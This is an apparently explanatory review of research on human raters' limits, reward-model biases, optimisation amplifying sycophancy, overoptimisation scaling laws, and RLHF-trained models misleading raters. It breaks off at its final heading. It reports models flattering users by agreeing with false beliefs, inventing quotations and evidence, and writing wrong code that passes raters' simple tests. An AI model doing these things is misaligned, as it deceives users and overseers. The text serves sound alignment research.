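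Two experts ranked every set of reports and agreed on 55% of the pairs. Random guessing among a win, a loss and a tie would give 33%. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair counts as half an agreement when only one expert declares a tie. But that rule could raise 55% to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more generous one.

Some of the disagreement arose because the reports were close in quality. When Hwang and colleagues limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality, the experts agreed substantially more often. The experts also had different priorities, with one expert's rankings following the reports' relevance and completeness and another giving much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

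Hwang and colleagues tested whether closer expertise matters by comparing two arrangements. In the "near-expert" arrangement, four of the five experts each judged reports on five existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" arrangement, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. The first row of the table compares the experts' overall rankings with an AI judge's overall score. The other rows show how often the AI judge agreed with the experts when both rated the same aspect of the reports.

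| What the experts judged | Agreement with near-experts | Agreement with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what the answer should contain | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support the claims they follow | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support from citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, and they suggest that people who know a literature well expect more support for each claim. The samples, 60 pairs of reports in one arrangement and 75 in the other, are too small to settle this. Chance alone could easily produce the difference of about eight points in the first row. The questions and one of the systems also changed between the arrangements.

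A follow-up gives more direct evidence about expertise. Experts reviewed passages where the AI judge had disagreed with them about relevance, and read its reasons. They could keep their own answer, switch to the AI judge's, or accept both as defensible. Near-experts and deep experts each kept their own answer only 15 to 17% of the time. When they didn't, near-experts switched to the AI judge's answer more often, whereas deep experts tended to accept both.

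The follow-up shows that people who know a topic less well give way more readily to the AI judge, so a near-expert is less likely than a deep expert to hold out when the judge is wrong about a specialised point. The study has no independent standard of relevance, so it can't show whether the near-experts were too easily swayed. The AI judge may have pointed out real mistakes, and the deep experts may have been stubborn about questions they had written themselves.

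None of this shows how much more accurate raters would be with more pay or time. When Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rate each aspect separately as well as rank the reports, each set of three reports took 90 minutes instead of 45 to 50, but the experts had extra questions to answer and were judging different reports. A proper test would give similar raters the same answers with known errors and vary only the time or the pay. First Proof did not do this either, as it gave its referees modest research funding and fixed the length of their meeting.

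### Disagreement about facts and about values

Two raters can disagree because one of them has missed something or because they want different things from an answer. Only the first kind of disagreement reflects a limit of human evaluation. It would disappear if both raters knew everything relevant, so more time or better tools may resolve it. If they would still disagree, they differ in values, and more checking can't show which of them is right.

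Mental-health advice involves both kinds of disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

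The three psychiatrists agreed very little. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for individual factors and was 0.27 for all factors together. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging their scores raised the correlation to 0.53, which is still only fair. The psychiatrists differed most over responses to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least over responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

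The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one considered it enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

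Both psychiatrists could see whether a response contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it should be there. If a developer averages their scores of 4 and 2, the reward model learns a 3, which neither would have given. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but not correct, because it would still depend on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer happened to hire.

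Jafari and colleagues generally attribute the disagreement to differing clinical philosophies rather than error, but their data do not support this for every factor. Whether a response fits the clinical evidence and how likely it is to lead to harm are largely questions of fact, yet the psychiatrists agreed poorly on these too, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.16. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. If clinicians struggle to predict harm to patients they have met, they probably also struggle to predict it from a single exchange of text. Interviews with three people about their own reasoning cannot separate such errors from differences in values.

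When voters on LMArena disagree about political questions, they disagree mostly about values. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on historical or political disputes in which one response took a side and the other laid out several views. The response that took a side won 54% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%, so the votes are consistent with an even split. Unlike the 74% for mathematics, this figure can't be used to judge whether voters overlooked anything, because there is no right choice to compare their votes with.

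### What people take for quality

Raters who cannot check an answer's substance tend to rely on features they can see. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Three of the researchers evaluated answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two others then analysed the evaluations.

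The evaluators treated length, density and the number of references as signs of quality. One complained that an answer's data were "not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts considered the answer clear and complete. Long answers with many references often scored well for credibility even when some references were irrelevant, out of date or impossible to open. In response to a question about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the analysts found that Gemini's answer was not proportionately better.

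The prompts in the last round contained deliberate falsehoods, so this round is the closest these studies come to a test with planted errors. One prompt asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction, even though they were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment. The study provides examples like this one, but three colleagues judging six prompts are too small a sample for a reliable detection rate.

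Confident wording has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Oliveira and colleagues, found that phrases such as "I am sure" significantly increase people's trust in a model's answer. Longer explanations also increased trust, even when they were less accurate.

Raters choose concise answers as well as elaborate ones. When LMArena voters chose between two correct mathematical answers, GPT-5.2 classified 50% of the winners as concise, 48% as elaborate, and 39% as richly structured, with features such as steps or tables. Jung and colleagues found that the two answers in these pairs shared fewer stylistic traits than answers paired at random, which suggests that style influenced the choice. But they do not report how common each trait was among the losing answers, so readers cannot tell from their figures which style voters favoured.

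Experts also rely on surface cues. A mathematician who sees an author handle the routine steps with care may reasonably expect the same care in the difficult ones. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), an essay on AI in mathematics, argues that readers develop such intuitions about reliability from papers written by people. But First Proof's referees found that AI-written proofs often gave meticulous detail for the routine parts and justified the hardest step only with a phrase like "standard arguments", or with a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

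Tiredness probably makes people rely more on such cues. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. Partly to reduce the effort, the researchers cut each round from ten prompts to seven and then six, and replaced detailed scales with yes-or-no questions. Because the prompts and the forms changed together, the study cannot isolate the effect of fatigue. But its evaluators had only a few dozen answers to read in each round, far fewer than a paid annotator may compare in a normal week.

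## How does training turn a small bias in ratings into a large change in behaviour?

Suppose raters choose a bulleted list over equally good prose in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the list's score is then 0.2 higher than the prose's. A program that draws one answer of each kind and keeps the higher-scoring one will pick the list every time, even though raters chose the prose in 45% of comparisons.

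A small bias in ratings can grow at two stages of training. The reward model learns the bias from raters' choices, and optimisation then produces more of the answers that score higher because of it.

### What reward models pick up from ratings

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate the effect of each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Comparing ordinary long and short answers would not isolate the effect of length, because long answers often contain more information. To test sycophancy, they used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?",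 and made one version of the answer more agreeable to the user.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the pairs as LLM evaluators, which are general language models prompted to pick the better answer.

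The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They also favoured vague answers much more often than people did. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much.

The results for jargon suggest that a reward model can acquire a bias that its raters do not have. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training collection, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. The explanation is probably that jargon in ordinary comparisons accompanies things raters value, such as detail, and the reward model's scores come to depend partly on the jargon.

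In the sycophancy comparisons, people chose the more agreeable version of an answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. The LLM evaluators chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Developers who use AI raters to avoid human biases may therefore end up with more sycophancy, at least on questions of opinion. The edits mainly changed how warmly an answer treated the user's view, so the results do not show how often any of these judges would accept a factual error.

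Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of all pairs, but part of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. Their agreement figures imply that the three people were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a clear majority. Three coin tosses come out the same 25% of the time, so no judge could reliably match these majorities.

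To reduce the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for length, lists and sycophancy were small enough to be due to chance, and for lists and sycophancy disagreement rose. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The researchers did not train language models with the corrected rewards.

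### How optimisation amplifies a bias

Once the reward model is fixed, a formula gives the effect of optimisation on any behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive it to study sycophancy, which they measure as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Ideal training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(βr) before rescaling. Call this factor the answer's weight, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's error and 0 for any other. Then

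share of agreeing answers after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

The covariance and the average exponential reward weight in the denominator are both taken over the starting model's answers. Because the average weight is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the rest. The same holds for lists, jargon or any other behaviour that g might mark.

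For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the starting share of answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the other answers.

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's error, and that agreement earns one extra point of reward while the answers are otherwise equal. At β = 2, an agreeing answer has a weight of about 7.39 and a correcting answer a weight of 1, so the average weight is 2.28. Training raises the share of agreeing answers by 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.39 / 2.28, or about 0.45, from 20% to 65%. The table gives the share after training for this case and two others.

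| Share before training | Extra reward for agreement | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.16% | 0.7% | 13% |

If a model almost never agrees with the error at the start, weak or moderate optimisation barely changes how often it agrees, because p(1 − p) is close to 0. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. But training at a given β multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting share, so strong enough optimisation can make even a very rare behaviour common.

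When optimisation is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The increase is then about β · p(1 − p) times the difference in means. For the first row of the table, this approximation gives 28% at β = 0.5, where the exact figure is 29%, but only 52% at β = 2, where the exact figure is 65%.

Under stronger optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can affect behaviour more than the average score does. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. If 20% of answers agree at the start, training at β = 0.5 reduces the share to 15%, as expected from the lower average score of agreeing answers. At β = 2, the charming answers become much more common, and the share that agree rises to 42%. A developer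 who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would expect that share to fall.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also optimise without retraining the model, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues give the change as

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. An answer at the very top has a U of 1, and raising any smaller U to the power N − 1 shrinks it towards 0, so a large N favours the highest-ranked answers.

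If agreeing answers always score highest and make up 20% of the total, best-of-N picks one whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8^N, or 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. Only the ranking matters, so an advantage of a hundredth of a point would have the same effect as a large one. Training at β = 2 with that small advantage would move the share only from 20% to 20.3%. In practice, scores vary for many other reasons, so such a small advantage would rarely put every agreeing answer on top.

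### From raters' choices to extra reward

The extra reward for agreement comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's error and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and comparisons are unlimited, the difference in mean reward equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in these pairs. If the odds are the same in every pair, the table's advantages of 1 and 0.2 mean that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% and 55% of the time. Raters might prefer it because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

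Counting votes can give a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the heavy losses bring the mean reward of agreeing answers below that of corrections. If giving each answer a single score cannot explain the raters' choices, as in Xing's example of answers A, B and C, even the average log-odds can point in the wrong direction.

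This bias favours whatever the user believes. A developer cannot remove it by including prompts from both sides of a debate, because raters may reward agreement with whichever side each prompt takes.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias on factual questions where the user also states a mistaken view. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. In other conversations, the user challenges a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct the mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

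The three reward models gave the correction a higher mean reward on most prompts, but gave the agreeing answers a higher one on roughly 30 to 40%. That share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next tested whether this measurement predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-N to a language model that had not written the original answers. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, the model endorsed the user's error more often as N grew. On the other prompts, optimisation reduced sycophancy. The same reward model had sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test mainly confirms that its preference carries over from one language model's answers to another's. A version of that language model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than its starting model.

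The 30 to 40% figure is an uncertain guide to how often human ratings favour agreement. The instruction to support the user may also have produced more assertive or encouraging prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Small reward models may be unable to identify the right answer, so they could favour an error that most human raters would have rejected. The prompts also include "What is your favorite color?", where the user suggests blue and agreeing is hardly a mistake.

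Newer reward models seem to be less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but much less in the four recent ones than in the older one. The older model was built on DeBERTa, the same family as the smallest model in Shapira and colleagues' study. The paper's tests also separate agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with one who is right, which matters for any remedy.

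### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They choose λ so that training leaves the share of agreeing answers no higher than it was in the starting model:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the first row of the table, this gives λ = 1 at every β, so the penalty removes exactly the extra point for agreement and the share stays at 20%. In the example with the charming answers, λ is 0 at β = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement, and about 0.53 at β = 2.

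This penalty produces the policy closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It lowers the total probability of agreeing answers, but leaves the relative probabilities within the agreeing group and within the correcting group unchanged. Training can therefore still improve clarity or tone within each group. The penalty does not make a model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF, so any agreement learned in earlier training remains.

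To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for answers that agree with the user. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the policy's internal activity. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse a belief through its choice of facts. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

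The developer must also know which of the users' beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Identifying false beliefs is easy for factual questions with an answer key, but on harder questions it requires the judgement that raters lack. The penalty is therefore most practical for errors the developer can already identify, such as common misconceptions.

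Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, because finding a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues left the end-to-end test to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

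Such a test would also have to check for side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for one bias redirects optimisation towards other biases. It cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues (2026) that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or length becomes more prone to both. A policy that can no longer earn reward by agreeing might instead earn it by writing longer or more confident corrections.

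### What overoptimisation curves measure

The best-known measurements of too much optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true preferences throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and checked the results with the gold model.

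The learned reward kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gold score R, set to 0 at the start, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: R = d(u − v·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(u − v·log d)

The constant u describes the early gains and v the rate at which they erode. (They are α and β in the paper, but this β is unrelated to optimisation strength.) Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the second, reinforcement learning loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to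 N = 60,000.

Random errors in the smaller reward model make the gold score rise more slowly than the learned reward. If these errors vary as much as the gold scores do, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of learned reward brings only half a point of gold score on average. But such errors would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

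Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting model. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

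Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model during training. Splitting the training into k rounds adds v·d·log k to the final gold score if u and v stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in later research, where repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation but brought smaller and smaller gains.

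*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these results to direct preference optimisation and related methods. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

True reward does not always rise and then fall during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the beginning, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the same answers as optimisation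 does, which the covariance in the amplification theorem also measures.

In the most recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how much a model can improve with a given number of comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 41%, because it doubles the logarithm.

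This prediction fitted the measured peaks closely, and far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root did. For the smallest reward model, however, growth in proportion to log M itself fitted almost as well. The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

More comparisons can average out random reversals, but errors that raters share would not appear in any of these curves, because answers are judged by the gold model or GPT-4. If the gold model had learned from people to score invented references highly, producing more of them would raise both a policy's learned reward and its gold score. The curves measure how far the learned reward departs from a stand-in for human ratings, so they miss errors in the ratings themselves. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand that only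 appeared to grasp as an example of what their setup misses.

Answers could be getting worse even if the curve never turned down. To find out whether they are, researchers have to count how many wrong answers people accept before and after training.

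## Does training on human ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models with about 7 billion parameters and had people judge the models' answers from before and after the training. People accepted many more of the wrong answers after the training, although the models were right about as often as before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that flaws in the training setup may account for much of this result.

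### Stories, programs and three rewards

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly stories and articles. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

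The researchers used three rewards in separate training runs:

- **Task-specific reward for stories.** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples in which people had judged an answer and its argument without a time limit.
- **General reward for stories.** A reward model learned from 38,716 votes cast on Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

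The researchers used a simple rule as the programming reward because they had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. They based the rule on a pilot study in which people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49, so the rule imitated human judgement better than a perfect check of correctness would have.

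Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about stories. They could see the whole story but had only three minutes per answer, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs.

These raters were probably more careful than typical annotators. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, and after a trial phase they dropped those who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had written an answer. Nobody judged the same question twice.

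### What the raters accepted

For each dataset, raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training. The table gives the changes in approval and correctness in percentage points. The error rate counts wrong answers that raters accepted (false positives) and correct answers that they did not accept.

| Reward in training | Approval | Correctness | Error rate | False positive rate |
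|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. The changes in approval, correctness and errors imply that, as a share of all answers, wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 9.3 percentage points and correct answers that they accepted rose by 0.1. With the task-specific reward, raters seem to have accepted fewer correct answers than before.

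Even before the model was trained with RLHF, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions about the stories, which had two options. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of these errors may reflect caution, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a rater who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong.

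The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison fair, since an improved model's remaining mistakes will mostly be on hard questions, where wrong answers may be more difficult to spot. It also leaves only about 100 questions for each comparison, but chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 18 to 24 points in samples of that size.

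The increase occurred across most raters rather than just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and nine of the ten programmers, though the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used their full three minutes on the stories in both cases, spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

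### How the trained models persuaded people

Both versions of the story model invented evidence. The starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its answers could begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to see. Wen and colleagues describe a question about redirecting funds to open access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both versions chose the wrong option, that publishers' funds would increase. The trained model supported it with apparent quotations from the article, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. A rater accepted the answer because of the statistics. Even if every figure had been accurate, a gain to the economy as a whole would not be evidence that publishers would have more money.

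The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests that a rater typically tried, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first. Its programs were also harder to read, with more branches and loops and fewer helper functions, which are short named pieces of code that each do one job. In one case, the starting model had put the central step into a helper function, and raters quickly found the error there. The trained model's program for the same problem used nested loops that were hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and it passed them all. However, it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program that raters had rejected.

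Not all the examples in the paper are like that one. For some problems, the trained model's program was also wrong but passed more of the official tests than the starting model's program did. A program counts as wrong if it fails a single test, so part of the rise in false positives could come from programs that were closer to being right.

The trained programs' success on simple tests is also unsurprising, since training rewarded them for passing simple tests. The skill did carry over to new tests, which the raters wrote themselves. But the researchers had built the raters' habit of using simple tests into the reward by hand. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward has the same blind spot as the raters, but not whether a reward model fitted to their ratings would have acquired it.

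### Training on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make a model's mistakes more convincing whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained models on the same tasks with a reward for true correctness, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

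In this control run, the story model's reward depended only on which option it chose, so training did not reward better arguments. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered that they were unsure. On the programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The comparison suggests that false positives rose in the main experiment because of what the training rewarded.

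Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They used a probe based on a method that Anthropic researchers developed for "sleeper agents", which are models that developers deliberately train to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The method detects a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

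One possible explanation is that the RLHF-trained model had no internal sign of wrongdoing for a probe to find. A sleeper agent has learned to switch between two kinds of behaviour, whereas a model rewarded for passing easy tests may write code that passes them without representing that the code is wrong. This behaviour can mislead people without any plan to do so, as can the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues define.

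### What the policy and the reward model could see

Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of a standard RLHF pipeline. They contrasted it with earlier work in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behaviour through special prompts, training examples or rewards. Chandna and colleagues dispute that the pipeline was standard. Intending to build on the experiment, they first ran the published code for the story task with the general reward. As in the original, learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

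The code limited the text to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and in roughly 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to settle the question. Without enough information, a policy can do little better than guess and then argue well for its guess.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could not check quotations or claims about the plot and could judge only whether an argument sounded right. In Xing's terms, the attention multiplier was 0 for any difference that only the story could reveal.

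The people whose judgements went into the task-specific reward model had not read the full stories either, as the first author of the original paper pointed out to Chandna and colleagues. But those people had other help, such as a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story, and sometimes a debate between two sides. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no such help.

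Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. The paper's table of training data does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The policy may have had more useful information than the figure of 86 to 88% suggests. GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, but a model can sometimes guess which of two options is more plausible from text that doesn't settle it. If Wen and colleagues' control run used the same shortened stories, it also suggests this, because the policy's accuracy improved when the reward depended on being right.

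The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off the problem description in about 30 to 35% of cases, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might learn to write dense code to fit that limit, which would help explain why raters found the programs hard to read. Chandna and colleagues still say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

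### What happened when the story was restored

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required replacing Llama 2, which can read at most 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before choosing an option. The original policy had chosen first and justified its choice afterwards.

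Learned reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% before training to 72% afterwards, while in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Training made the policy more accurate when the reward model could compare an argument with the story and the policy could find the answer in the story.

The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to see what difference it made. They kept the new language model and the new instructions but again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain in the corrected run. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which learned reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return.

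This undermines Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the reward hacking in the original run was entirely due to the missing text. If that were true, removing the text again should have brought it back. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it, but the researchers did not test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile under either explanation, which is fair, since a result that disappears with a slightly newer model or a better prompt may not apply to other systems.

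Their definition of reward hacking also omits the effect that matters most here, which is that arguments can become more convincing while accuracy stays the same. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to persuade. Only people judging the answers could reveal this, and nobody judged the answers from the corrected run or the ablation.

For the same reason, the corrected run doesn't show that its remaining mistakes were easy to spot. It does show why accuracy matters so much to the overall harm. Suppose that raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before this training and 70.2% afterwards, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Although each mistake would have become harder to catch, accepted wrong answers would still have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because the policy made far fewer mistakes.

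Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial. They corrected only one of the three training setups because their computing budget was limited and each run used eight large graphics processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem because that reward model never saw the story either. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user approval. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators.

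### The reply, and what remains of the result

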